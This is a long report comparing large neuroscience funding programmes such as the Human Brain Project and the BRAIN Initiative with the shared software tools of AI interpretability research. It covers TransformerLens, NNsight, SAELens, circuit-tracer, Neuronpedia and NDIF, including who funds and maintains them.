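The EU paid €406 million of the total, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, and partners contributed the rest. The HBP did not simulate a whole human brain, but it produced a detailed atlas of about 200 brain regions and computer hardware modelled on neurons. Its researchers also built personalised brain models to help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures. A trial of these models recruited 356 patients at 11 French hospitals.

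The project's main legacy is EBRAINS, an online platform that offers brain data, atlases, simulation software and access to supercomputers. It had 8,475 returning users when the HBP ended. For comparison, the analysis package Brainstorm has more than 43,000 registered accounts. Many of those accounts are probably inactive, and EBRAINS offers much more than one package, but 8,475 users is still a small audience for a project the size of the HBP.

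*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), written by an outside panel for the Commission, gave a very favourable verdict. The panel judged the HBP mainly as an attempt to build research infrastructure. On that basis the project succeeded, and it exceeded nine of its own 15 performance targets. The original grant proposal partly supports judging it this way, because it put infrastructure first and said the project would "ultimately" emulate the brain's abilities. However, the public had heard Markram's ten-year promise, and many scientists judged the project by that.

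Frégnac, a member of the HBP, said at the end of the project, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was not involved, complained that the project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer. But John Ngai, director of the US BRAIN Initiative, called EBRAINS a valuable tool and defended gathering data when the steps towards a larger goal are uncertain.

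Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubted that the HBP would have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the project lost its credibility through the same exaggeration that won it the money, and other applicants for flagship-sized grants will be tempted to exaggerate too.

After ten years and hundreds of millions of euros, the HBP reached its last months without secure funding for EBRAINS, its most useful product. In March 2023, six months before the HBP closed, the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep the platform running. It reopened the call that June and awarded the money in January 2024, for work until 2026. That comes to about €13 million a year, or a fifth of what the HBP had spent annually.

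### Ten years of the BRAIN Initiative

The BRAIN Initiative, which the United States announced in 2013, met similar scepticism. Theil credits NIH with responding better. NIH asked 15 scientists to define the programme, and they spent a year doing so, partly in public workshops. It then let many teams compete for grants. By 2023 it had made 1,575 awards to 1,705 lead scientists at 265 institutions (Miller, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *The BRAIN Initiative*).

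One of the programme's best-known results, a catalogue of the cell types in the mouse brain, did come from a large, coordinated project. *BRAIN @ 10* (Ngai, 2024) describes how NIH began in 2014 with ten pilot projects to develop and test methods, then expanded the work in 2017. More than 250 researchers eventually took part. They sequenced genetic material from over 32 million cells and identified more than 5,000 types. Ngai is not a neutral judge of his own programme, but starting with pilots was sensible because they could have exposed a bad method before NIH paid to use it on a whole brain.

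The most detailed evaluation of BRAIN is *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience*, by Bader, Bingham and colleagues. It covers BRAIN's grants for research on neural circuits, which totaled about $1 billion from 2014 to 2023. It found that teams received $403 million, while single laboratories and small collaborations received $384 million. Another $100 million went to research with human patients and $65 million to computational tools. All the named authors work at NIH, so the agency was evaluating its own grants.

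They linked each grant to its papers and counted the citations. They also calculated a Relative Citation Ratio, which compares a paper's citations with those of papers from the same year on similar topics. A ratio of 1 is typical. For comparison, they examined 115 ordinary NIH grants in the same fields, which had led to 1,951 papers.

The large team awards produced the most papers and citations per award. BRAIN's other awards generally earned fewer citations than the ordinary grants, though their individual papers tended to have higher ratios. Per million dollars, the ordinary grants were among the best performers, along with the awards for teams, computational tools and pilot studies in humans. One could therefore cite this analysis to argue that NIH should fund more teams or more ordinary grants.

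Bader and colleagues measured the popularity of the new tools by counting the "stars" that users gave them on the code-sharing website GitHub. Software for calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when active, received many stars. But giving a star takes one click and doesn't show that a laboratory relies on the software.

The figures on renewal may be more useful to a funder because they include projects that went no further, which collections of success stories rarely count. Of the first 17 team grants, which lasted three years, 59 percent led to a five-year team award. Only 13 percent of the small exploratory grants led to a larger BRAIN grant. The other projects did not necessarily fail, since some may have finished their work.

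The first version of *The NIH BRAIN Initiative’s Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023* had no comparison group, so eLife rated its evidence for impact "incomplete". In response, the NIH team added the 115 ordinary grants for comparison. One reviewer also questioned whether the Relative Citation Ratio was useful, and the team defended it.

The comparison group still can't show what the money would have done elsewhere. Teams that win a tough competition are probably already stronger than average. A big team also has more people writing papers, and a paper can credit several grants, so some of these papers would have appeared without BRAIN. NIH could learn more by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, since the two groups should be similar. This comparison would still miss effects on everyone else, such as scientists who changed their research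 topic because BRAIN had money for it.

### A budget with an end date

Congress funded BRAIN through annual base funding to NIH and additional money under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a payment schedule up to fiscal year 2026. The figures below for 2025 and 2026 come from The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in bad NIH funding bill*. Those for 2023 and 2024 are estimates based on the 2024 cut and BRAIN's spending the year before.

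| Fiscal year | Base funding | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $230 million | About $450 million | About $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | About $170 million | About $400 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |

The 2024 cut was $278 million, about 40 percent. Miller and colleagues, who were campaigning for more money, report that NIH then stopped accepting new applications for its Targeted BRAIN Circuits Projects. Single laboratories and small collaborations had received about two-fifths of the circuits money through this programme.

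The 2026 increase was the last payment on the schedule, and that fiscal year ended on 30 September. If base funding stayed at $234 million, BRAIN's budget would fall another 45 percent, to about a third of its 2023 level. Supporters asked Congress for nearly $500 million, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. Alice Luo Clayton, a former adviser to the initiative, said the end of the Cures Act money was "not a surprise".

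It is hard to say how much the cuts have damaged shared resources. The NWB file format lost its main BRAIN grant in 2026, but BRAIN's total budget rose that year, so the cuts may not be the main reason for the loss. The data archives face a more direct risk because they were applying for new grants just as the Cures Act money was about to end. A year without funding could do more lasting harm to an archive than to a laboratory, which can often postpone an experiment, because the archive may lose its engineers for good.

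### One large bet or many smaller ones?

The essay in The Transmitter that praised Neuropixels as a medium-sized bet opposes anything on the scale of the HBP, mainly on the grounds that neuroscientists don't agree on what they need. The Human Genome Project also had opponents, but many biologists accepted that a full sequence would be valuable and that somebody would collect it eventually. Neuroscientists have no such agreement about connectomes, whole-brain recordings or simulations. The essay also warns that a giant project would probably follow a senior scientist's established idea and draw younger people into it. American scientists already wait longer for independence than they used to, with the average age at first major NIH grant rising from about 35 in 1980 to 44 in 2020.

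Some simple arithmetic supports spreading the money. Suppose €600 million could pay for one project with a 20 percent chance of a breakthrough, or 40 projects at €15 million with a 5 percent chance each. The chance that at least one of the 40 succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

This assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently and that a €15 million project can produce something as valuable as a €600 million one. The second assumption is sometimes false. A €15 million project could not map an entire mouse brain, because proofreading alone might cost $1 billion.

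Several scientists who discussed team science with The Transmitter also want small groups to dominate. Selmaan Chettih, a postdoctoral researcher at Columbia University, would keep most NIH money in traditional grants and let companies and nonprofits pay for large teams. Jorg Grandl of Duke University accepts that some projects need very large teams but worries about inefficiency and less rigorous science. Joshua Sanes, an emeritus professor at Harvard, wants more ways to fund big science if they are not too prescriptive, but thinks the best ideas start in small laboratories.

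Ngai, by contrast, favours large projects that proceed in stages, and argues that the cell catalogue was "simply beyond the reach of any one research group". Katrin Amunts, the HBP's scientific director from 2016, argues that researchers have to study the brain at many levels at once, which takes many kinds of specialist. The HBP's mediators also accepted a large project, as long as it had concrete goals and a realistic timetable.

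Much of this disagreement depends on what the large project would make. A rough comparison of four projects suggests that whether other laboratories want what a project makes matters more than the project's size.

| Project | Intended product | Demand beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropixels | A probe with hundreds of recording sites | Strong: laboratories were already using cruder probes | Delivered about two years late |
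| FlyWire | A wiring diagram of the fly brain | Strong: laboratories were already tracing the neurons they needed | Delivered and widely reused |
| International Brain Laboratory | A map of brain activity during one decision | Mainly among its members | Delivered after eight years |
| Human Brain Project | A simulated human brain | Weak: many laboratories refused to join | Not delivered, but left a data platform |

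Other laboratories could use the probe and the wiring diagram without sharing their makers' theories of the brain. But the builders of a simulation have to decide which biological details matter, and neuroscientists disagree about that. Four projects are too few to prove that this difference matters, but a funder can at least ask whether laboratories want a tool before paying for it.

Team grants also need not be enormous. BRAIN's 20 large team awards had cost $280.7 million by 2023, or about $14 million each, which is close to the budget for the third Neuropixels probe. The favourable results for teams in NIH's analysis therefore support funding medium-sized projects but provide little evidence about projects as large as the HBP.

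### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested what standard neuroscience methods could do if a well-run project supplied a perfect wiring diagram and perfect recordings. They studied the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, which engineers understand completely. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next.

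Another team had already photographed the chip, traced its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor in the simulation or remove any one of them. They treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as behaviours of an animal, and analysed the chip much as neuroscientists analyse brains.

| Method | Result | Problem |
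|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent "types" | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and the other 385 stopped only some games | No transistor is specialised for one game; each helps with simple operations such as addition |
| Match activity to the picture | A few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel | None of those examined was directly related to that brightness |
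| Average the activity in each area | Rhythms resembling those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether past activity in one area helps predict another's | Some true influences between parts of the chip | It missed other influences that certainly exist |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | These signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

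None of the methods revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions, which computer science undergraduates learn. Many of the results would have looked respectable in a paper about the brain. A neuroscientist who found cells that an animal needed for one task but not another might well conclude that those cells were specialised for the first.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip differs from a brain in many ways. Their test was also rather harsh, because they simulated only the start-up of each game, when the chip is doing many things at once. They think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Newer methods might also do better. Still, the chip is far smaller and simpler than a mouse's brain, so a method that fails on it deserves some suspicion.

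The simulation would have been impossible without the chip's wiring diagram, so the study is no reason to stop collecting data. But better instruments don't supply a theory of what the system is doing, and a funder who pays only for instruments may get a large collection of misleading results. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand. Ground-truth recordings serve the same purpose in spike sorting. Interpretability researchers could test their tools on small models they build to compute in a known way.

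## What shared tools do interpretability researchers have, and who maintains them?

Jonas and Kording could remove any transistor from their chip because the chip was a simulation. Interpretability researchers can similarly remove parts of an open-weight model, and free software libraries let them do it in a few lines of code. Most of these libraries depend on one or two people to maintain them, and it is often unclear who pays those people.

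### One experiment, step by step

*MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) repeated parts of a well-known 2023 study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that runs on a laptop. The 2023 study examined how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", for which it usually finds the right answer, "Mary".

A researcher first loads a model. Most open-weight models are available from Hugging Face, a company that also publishes Transformers, the standard library for running them. An interpretability library such as TransformerLens or NNsight adds hook points, where the researcher's code can read or replace activations.

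The researcher then runs the model on the sentence and records the activations. This example focuses on attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 of them across 12 layers.

To find out which heads matter, the researcher also runs the model on a corrupted version of the sentence, such as one with different names. They then take one head's output from the corrupted run and insert it at the same place in a run on the original sentence, a technique called activation patching. If the head helps produce the answer, the model's preference for "Mary" should shrink.

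The model gives every possible next word a score, known as a logit. The usual measure *s* is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", averaged over many similar sentences. The effect of a patch, as a percentage, is

100 × (*s*(patched) − *s*(original)) ÷ *s*(original).

Makou and colleagues patched every head in turn. The three heads that lowered *s* most were the three "name movers" that the 2023 study had identified. But when the team replaced the output of these heads with average values, *s* rose only from 3.484 to 3.520. The patching result shows that the heads can affect the answer, but the model may not depend on them, and silencing brain regions has produced similar surprises.

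Next, the researcher can find which features were active. SAELens, a library for training and using sparse autoencoders, loads a ready-made dictionary and converts the recorded activations into features. The website Neuronpedia has a page for each feature in many public dictionaries, with a short label and the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

A library called circuit-tracer can then draw a graph of how the features influence one another as the model produces its answer. It needs a special kind of dictionary, so the researcher might have to switch from GPT-2 to a model that has one, such as Google's Gemma 2 2B. They can change a feature's value and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

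Finally, they can post the graph on Neuronpedia, where others can open it in a browser. Another library, pyvene, lets researchers save an intervention as a file and share it through Hugging Face, according to Stanford NLP, the university group that publishes it.

One fairly simple experiment can therefore involve four or five tools, which use different names for the same parts of a model and store results differently. MURANO, released in August 2026, is meant to fix this by wrapping several existing libraries. The researcher lists the steps in order, and each step passes its results to the next. The head-patching experiment takes 17 statements of code in MURANO and 35 in NNsight. MURANO's developers made these counts themselves and did not test whether researchers find it easier to use.

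### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

The main technical difference between the libraries is how they handle a model's original code. Until 2026, the developers of TransformerLens rewrote every architecture (the arrangement of a model's parts) in one uniform form, so an experiment written for one model would run on others with few changes. But each new architecture took a lot of work, and any difference between the copy and the original could cause errors. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls adding models the "single biggest pain point" of the earlier versions. Support for new models fell behind, leaving a backlog of requests.

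NNsight wraps the original code instead. *NNsight and NDIF* explains that the library turns the researcher's instructions into a graph of what to read and change, then executes the graph as the model runs. The model can be on a remote computer. The activations are those of the original model, and researchers can usually use a new architecture as soon as Transformers supports it. pyvene also works on existing models without rewriting them.

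The drawback is that each architecture keeps its own names for its parts. GPT-2's layers are under "transformer.h" and those of Meta's Llama models are under "model.layers", so code written for one fails on the other. Experiments can also break when Transformers changes. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, gives an example from version 4.54. Layers in Llama and Qwen models used to return a bundle of items, with the activations first, but after the update they returned only the activations. A script that still took the first item could get the activations for only the first prompt in a batch, with no error message. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments.

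His library, nnterp, is built on NNsight and uses the same names for the parts of more than 50 models. Each time it loads a model, it automatically tests a few things, such as whether the activations have the expected shape and whether an intervention changes the output. These tests caught the problem with version 4.54 on the day it appeared.

TransformerLens has also switched to wrapping. Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, keeps the Transformers code and adds adapters that translate each architecture's names into standard ones. It launched with support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models. Version 2 supported about 200 models, according to its maintainer at the time. Somebody still has to write each adapter, but that is much less work than rewriting a model. Larson is building a tool that will have Claude write a first draft.

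The field tried both rewriting and wrapping for several years, and the developers of its best-known rewriting library concluded that wrapping was better. The switch took them more than a year of work on version 3.0, and users with older code will eventually have to update it.

The Transformers code is still slow when a tool wraps it. On 31 August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, which builds on vLLM, a program companies use to serve models to many people at once. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports that it processes text over 40 times as fast as Transformers when running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large Chinese model. Interp-engine offers 34 standard hook points.

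### Dictionaries with millions of features

Training sparse autoencoders for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing, so it makes sense for one well-equipped group to do it and share the results. Google DeepMind did this for its Gemma 2 models in 2024 with a collection called Gemma Scope. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, which covers ten Gemma 3 models. They come in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with and without further training for chat.

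Every layer of each model has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features, and four layers also have dictionaries of about a million. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that users can browse more than 64 million features on Neuronpedia.

The collection also includes transcoders, the dictionaries that circuit tracing needs. In each layer, attention heads move information between words, and then a part called the MLP processes the result at each word separately. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using only a few active features. It therefore approximates a step in the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point.

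Nobody could label all these features by hand. If a person spent as long on each one as FlyWire's proofreaders spent on each neuron, about 28.5 minutes, the work would take

64,000,000 × 0.475 hours ÷ 2,000 ≈ 15,200 person-years.

Researchers therefore have language models write the labels. In the method McDougall and colleagues used, a model reads some texts that activate a feature and some that don't, and writes an explanation of the difference. It then uses the explanation to pick out the texts that activate the feature from a shuffled set. The more it gets right, the higher the explanation scores. Explanations of features that are active less often tend to score higher.

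People can sometimes explain neurons better than language models do. Neuronpedia began as a game in which players wrote explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 small. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that the game collected more than 10,000 explanations and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the gap has probably narrowed or reversed.

Automatic labels can also be accurate but too general to be useful. When Neuronpedia added a model that OpenAI had trained only on Python code, the usual method produced labels like "snippets of code", which would fit nearly every feature. The team had to write a special version to get labels such as "for loop and its iterable". Neuronpedia had earlier added another method that also considers the words a feature makes the model more likely to produce.

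A high score shows that a label predicts when a feature is active, but not what the model uses the feature for. Makou and colleagues looked for a California feature in Gemma 2 2B by running the model on six sentences that mentioned the state. They chose a feature that was active on the word "California" and that made the model more likely to produce the word. They added this feature to the model's activations while it answered four unrelated prompts. At a moderate strength, two answers contained broken or repeated bits of words. At the highest strength, all four answers repeated "California" or "Sacramento". The label was reasonable, but adding the feature did not steer the model smoothly towards the topic.

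Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has "deprioritized fundamental research" on tools like sparse autoencoders, though it still hopes the release will be useful. Others share its doubts about these tools. When Gemma 4 came out, Decode Research, the small organisation behind Neuronpedia, trained a set of dictionaries for it, which Neuronpedia dates to May 2026.

### Circuit tracers and lenses

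Lindsey and colleagues made their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with Anthropic's internal tools. On 29 May 2025 the company released a version of these tools for open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the code to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who were in the company's fellowship programme for outside researchers. Two Anthropic researchers mentored them, and Decode Research built the web page where users can make and explore the graphs.

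The method relies on a convenient property of transcoders. If the researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. Suppose an earlier feature has strength *f* and direction *d*, and a later feature responds to activations in the direction *e*. When no attention head comes between them, the direct influence is roughly

*f* × (*d* · *e*),

where *d* · *e* is large if the two directions line up. The program calculates influences between the active features, including those that pass through attention heads, and removes the least important parts of the graph.

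Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph can't show why a head drew on one earlier word and not another. In April 2026 Neuronpedia added an extension by the group OpenMOSS that breaks attention into features too. So far it works on one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna et al., 2025) reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Since January 2026 the library has accepted any model in Transformers, provided the user writes a short list matching the model's parts to standard names. The user also needs suitable transcoders, which many models lack.

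Lenses are simpler tools that turn an activation directly into words. The spider experiment used a Jacobian lens, which Anthropic released in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each number at an earlier layer would change each number in the model's final activations. Averaging these tables over many positions in many texts gives one matrix, *J*, for each layer. Multiplying an activation by *J* translates it into the final layer's terms, so the model's output step can convert it into a list of likely words.

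Some positions give very noisy tables, which spoil the average. In October 2026 Anthropic published an improved version, the J++ lens, from a fellowship project by Kola Ayonrinde. It sorts the activations at each layer into groups, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and combines them:

*J* = *w*₁*J*₁ + *w*₂*J*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*J*ₖ

Training sets the weights *w*, mostly by discarding groups that give poor results. It still produces one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it in place of the original. The code, the lenses and a demonstration on Neuronpedia are public.

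In July Neuronpedia offered ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 models, the largest of which was Llama 70B, and asked the public to contribute lenses for bigger ones. Most of these releases now end up on Neuronpedia. When it published its own code and data in March 2025, it held over 4 terabytes, with 60 million features from 11 models. Gemma Scope 2 alone has since added about 60 million more. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) lists seven announcements between January and October 2026, including one for a viewer that covers more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

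### Who keeps the tools working?

| Tool | Original developers | Who pays | Current maintainers | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda | Donations in 2025; current funder unclear | Jonah Larson, with Bryce Meyer | Version 3.0, April 2026 |
| NNsight | NDIF, at Northeastern University | US National Science Foundation | NDIF team; number unclear | Code and website updates, April 2026 |
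| nnterp | Clément Dumas | Unclear | Mainly Dumas; NDIF now hosts the code | April 2026 |
| pyvene | A Stanford team | Unclear | Unclear | September 2025 |
| SAELens | Joseph Bloom and others | Decode Research's donors | David Chanin, with volunteers | July 2026 |
| MURANO | Technical University of Darmstadt | German federal and state funders | Its eight authors | Released August 2026 |
| circuit-tracer | Two Anthropic fellows | Anthropic at first; current funder unclear | Mainly Michael Hanna | July 2026 |
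| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Google | Six authors; the dictionaries are finished | Labels still in progress, January 2026 |
| Jacobian lenses | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and its fellows; Neuronpedia hosts them | J++ lens, October 2026 |
| Neuronpedia and interp-engine | Johnny Lin | Three AI safety funds by 2025; current amounts not public | Mainly Lin | October 2026 |

"Unclear" in the table means that the project's public pages don't give a clear answer. Projects may have been active after the dates shown. For example, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded a change to pyvene on 1 September 2025, the last day it checked, so it would have missed any later changes. The Stanford NLP package page still describes pyvene as "under active development". NDIF's project list shows updates to NNsight in April 2026, and the package has since reached version 0.8.4.

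Maintaining a shared tool can take little money, as TransformerLens shows. Meyer writes in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he became its main maintainer in the spring of 2024, working part time. In 2025 he used Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, to ask for $10,000 for two months of work on the new version and $3,000 for an assistant. Nanda, who created the library but no longer runs it, paid for the two months. Meyer later reported having full-time funding until the end of the year but didn't name the source. In February 2026 he stepped back and Larson, a former colleague, took over. Larson's announcement of version 3.0 doesn't mention a funder.

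Meyer's request comes to $60,000 a year. At the time, more than 500 public code repositories depended on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and several AI safety organisations, so the annual cost was about $120 per repository. NIH paid almost eight times Meyer's annual request in a single year to support users of Open Ephys, the program that laboratories use with Neuropixels. Investors have put far more money into companies. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes a deal worth 2,500 times Meyer's annual request.

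Neuronpedia's funding is harder to trace. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Decode Research as its operator and Ashgro, a nonprofit, as its fiscal sponsor, which means Ashgro can receive donations on its behalf. Lin thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and AISTOF in 2025 but did not give amounts. The project's public donation page, *Decode*, lists one donor, David Chanin, who also maintains SAELens for the organisation.

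These maintainer counts are similar to Westner and colleagues' estimate of one to three people per brain-recording package. Interpretability packages also build on one another. MURANO depends on nnterp, which depends on NNsight, which uses Transformers. If Dumas stopped updating nnterp, MURANO would be at risk even if all eight of its own developers stayed.

### What is missing?

The most visible problem is duplication. Makou and colleagues compared eight tools in August 2026 and found that seven could record activations and five could patch them without extra code. Only MURANO covered all seven operations they considered, though they chose the list themselves and did not compare quality. Interp-engine appeared the same month, and Neuronpedia had already featured InterpKit, another attempt at an easy library for every model. In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna and colleagues justified a new library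 partly because, they argued, existing tools were "spread across multiple libraries".

Reproductions are much rarer. When Makou and colleagues repeated the study of Mary and John, one reported effect held for only two of the three heads they tested. They also repeated a study of a direction in Llama 2 that separates true statements from false ones. Adding this direction to false statements closed 88 percent of the gap between the model's "true" and "false" scores, close to the original 85 percent. But in a related test of how well such directions classify statements, some results differed from the original by more than ten percentage points. The model was the same, so differences that large must come from the data, the code or the settings.

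A few volunteers are trying to make reproducing results routine. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) features a program by Zach Goldfine that has an AI agent repeat a paper's experiment on another model and fill in a standard table of results. He has used it on six open models for a draft replication of Anthropic's study of emotions. Goldfine was taking an introductory interpretability course at the time, which suggests that few established researchers do this work.

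Researchers also agree on few benchmarks. McDougall and colleagues write that there is "no consensus" on how to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder. On one benchmark, AxBench, simple methods steered models better than sparse autoencoders did, but according to a later paper, sparse autoencoders can do better. SAELens now includes a test with 16,000 artificial features, where researchers know the right answer in advance. However, real features may behave differently from artificial ones, just as real brain recordings may differ from simulated ones.

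Support for the newest large models is patchy. *NDIF*, a conference poster, reports a survey of 184 recent interpretability studies that found a 40 percent gap on a standard knowledge test between the models researchers commonly study and the best available. TransformerLens 3.0 launched without its old option for splitting a model across several processors, which large models need. Transformers added Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, on 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Goodfire has run interpretability methods on a model of that size, Kimi K2 Thinking, but its engineers had to modify a high-speed server program to do so.

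Finally, results are easy to lose. Lin and colleagues observe that AI has made new interpretability tools cheap to build, often needing only "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", but the results are hard to find and poorly organised. In April 2026 they launched Interpretability Explorer, a public map of tools, papers and replications that anyone can add to. It mainly links to material stored elsewhere, so its entries can stop working if those pages are moved or deleted. NDIF has started a common format for exchanging results and a collection of code for published experiments. None of these is yet a lasting archive like DANDI.

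### Is the competition useful?

Many developers would probably tell a funder that a young field benefits more from competing tools than from one standard library, and there is good evidence for this view. When Lin's team checked interp-engine against rival libraries on more than 50 models, it found wrong outputs in several places in the other libraries and helped correct them. With only one library, those errors could have spread unnoticed into many papers.

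An early standard might also have been the wrong one. If a funder had chosen a single library in 2023, TransformerLens would have been the obvious candidate, and the field could have committed to rewriting every new model. NNsight showed that wrapping existing models was practical. Duplicating tools also takes less work now because AI writes much of the code, including much of interp-engine's.

This is a strong argument for leaving the libraries alone, but it doesn't apply to the other gaps. Researchers can check five libraries against one another, but five separate archives would mostly make results harder to find. A benchmark is useful only if rival teams agree to use it. Competition also doesn't help much when a maintainer leaves. TransformerLens had a successor ready because Meyer happened to have an interested former colleague.

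## How can researchers study open models too large for their own computers?

Researchers can study GPT-2 with a free library and a laptop, but the largest open-weight models need equipment that few universities own. A researcher who borrows this equipment still has to get the model running on it. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, keeps large models loaded on a shared computer so that researchers can run experiments on them remotely.

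### What a large model needs

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights alone take up

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes.

The graphics processors (GPUs) that run such models often have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone require eleven of them. Activations take up more memory while the model runs.

If somebody else ran the model, a researcher could in principle download the activations and study them at home. At each of its 126 layers, the model computes 16,384 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Saving them all for a text of 1,000 tokens takes

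1,000 × 126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.1 gigabytes.

At 60 megabytes a second, that download would take more than a minute, and a study may use thousands of texts. Interventions would take even longer, because the altered activations have to be sent back before the model can continue. But researchers rarely need all the activations, and those for one token at one layer take up only 33 kilobytes. So it makes sense to run the researcher's code where the model runs and send back only the numbers they ask for.

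*NNsight and NDIF*, the paper that introduced the service, argues that these difficulties keep researchers studying weak models. Of the papers it surveyed from February 2023 onwards, 60.6 percent studied models scoring below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing earns about 25 percent. Hardware is probably only part of the reason, since small models are also easier to understand.

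### One experiment on NDIF

The paper gives a simple example using Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the 405B model. The prompt is "The truth is the", and the researcher sets three neurons in one layer to 10. This reverses the meaning of the model's output, which becomes "lie", for instance, instead of "truth". On NDIF, the experiment would go as follows.

1. The researcher gets a free key, as NDIF's *Get Started* explains, and opens the model in NNsight, the library that NDIF's team develops. NNsight loads only an outline of the model's parts, without the weights, so a laptop can cope.
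2. They write a few lines of Python that give the prompt, change the three neurons and mark the output for saving. The setting "remote=True" directs the job to NDIF.
3. NNsight does not run these lines on the laptop. It packages them and sends them to NDIF, where a server checks the key and puts the request in the queue for that model.
4. The model starts processing the prompt. When it reaches the chosen layer, the researcher's instructions change the three neurons, and the model carries on from the altered values.
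5. The server returns the values that the researcher marked and discards the rest.

Researchers studying the same model share one loaded copy. Their experiments don't interfere with one another, because each change applies to a single run and doesn't alter the stored weights. On a conventional supercomputer, each group loads its own copy on its own machines. Five groups studying Llama 405B at the same time would need 55 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If they shared a copy, they would need only 11, though they would sometimes have to wait for one another.

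Researchers can also bundle several runs into one request. In an example from NNsight's guide, the first run processes "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of". A later run inserts activations from that sentence into one about Shaquille O'Neal, to see whether the model changes the sport. The activations stay on the server, and the bundle waits in the queue only once.

The Allen Institute's OpenScope programme works on a similar principle, but staff must carry out each experiment. By contrast, NDIF's *The Fabric* describes automatic jobs that can finish in a fraction of a second.

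### From a graph to running code

In the original design, NNsight sent the server a graph of what to read and change, which the paper calls an "intervention graph", instead of the researcher's code. Researchers could save the graph as a file, keep successive versions of it and run it again elsewhere.

The graph also addresses a security problem. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, let researchers run any code inside a model, so it was unsafe for several people to share one copy, and each user needed their own. A graph can contain only operations that the server recognises, which makes sharing much safer.

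Recent versions of NNsight no longer work this way, although *NNsight and NDIF*'s project page still describes the graph. According to NNsight's guide, the library now extracts the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code needs a layer's activations, it pauses until the model has computed them, then continues with the actual values. For remote jobs, NNsight now sends source code, which works even if the laptop and the server have different versions of Python.

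This is easier for researchers, because ordinary "if" statements and printed messages now work as they would in any other program. But researchers must request layers in the order the model computes them. Code that accesses layer 5 and then layer 2 fails, because the model has already passed layer 2.

However, the paper's security argument no longer applies to the software. If the server runs users' code, NDIF needs another way to restrict what that code can do. A university that wants to install NDIF for outside users should examine those restrictions before relying on the paper.

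### How much time does sharing save?

NDIF's developers tested the service on activation patching, using a batch of 32 sentences like the one about Mary and John. They compared it with a conventional machine on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On the conventional machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF had almost no loading time because the models were already in memory. Communication with the server added a roughly constant delay, but NDIF was still faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

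The speed advantage comes from NDIF's hardware and already loaded models, not from NNsight. On the same machine, NNsight and three other libraries each took about a third of a second to patch Llama 3.1 8B.

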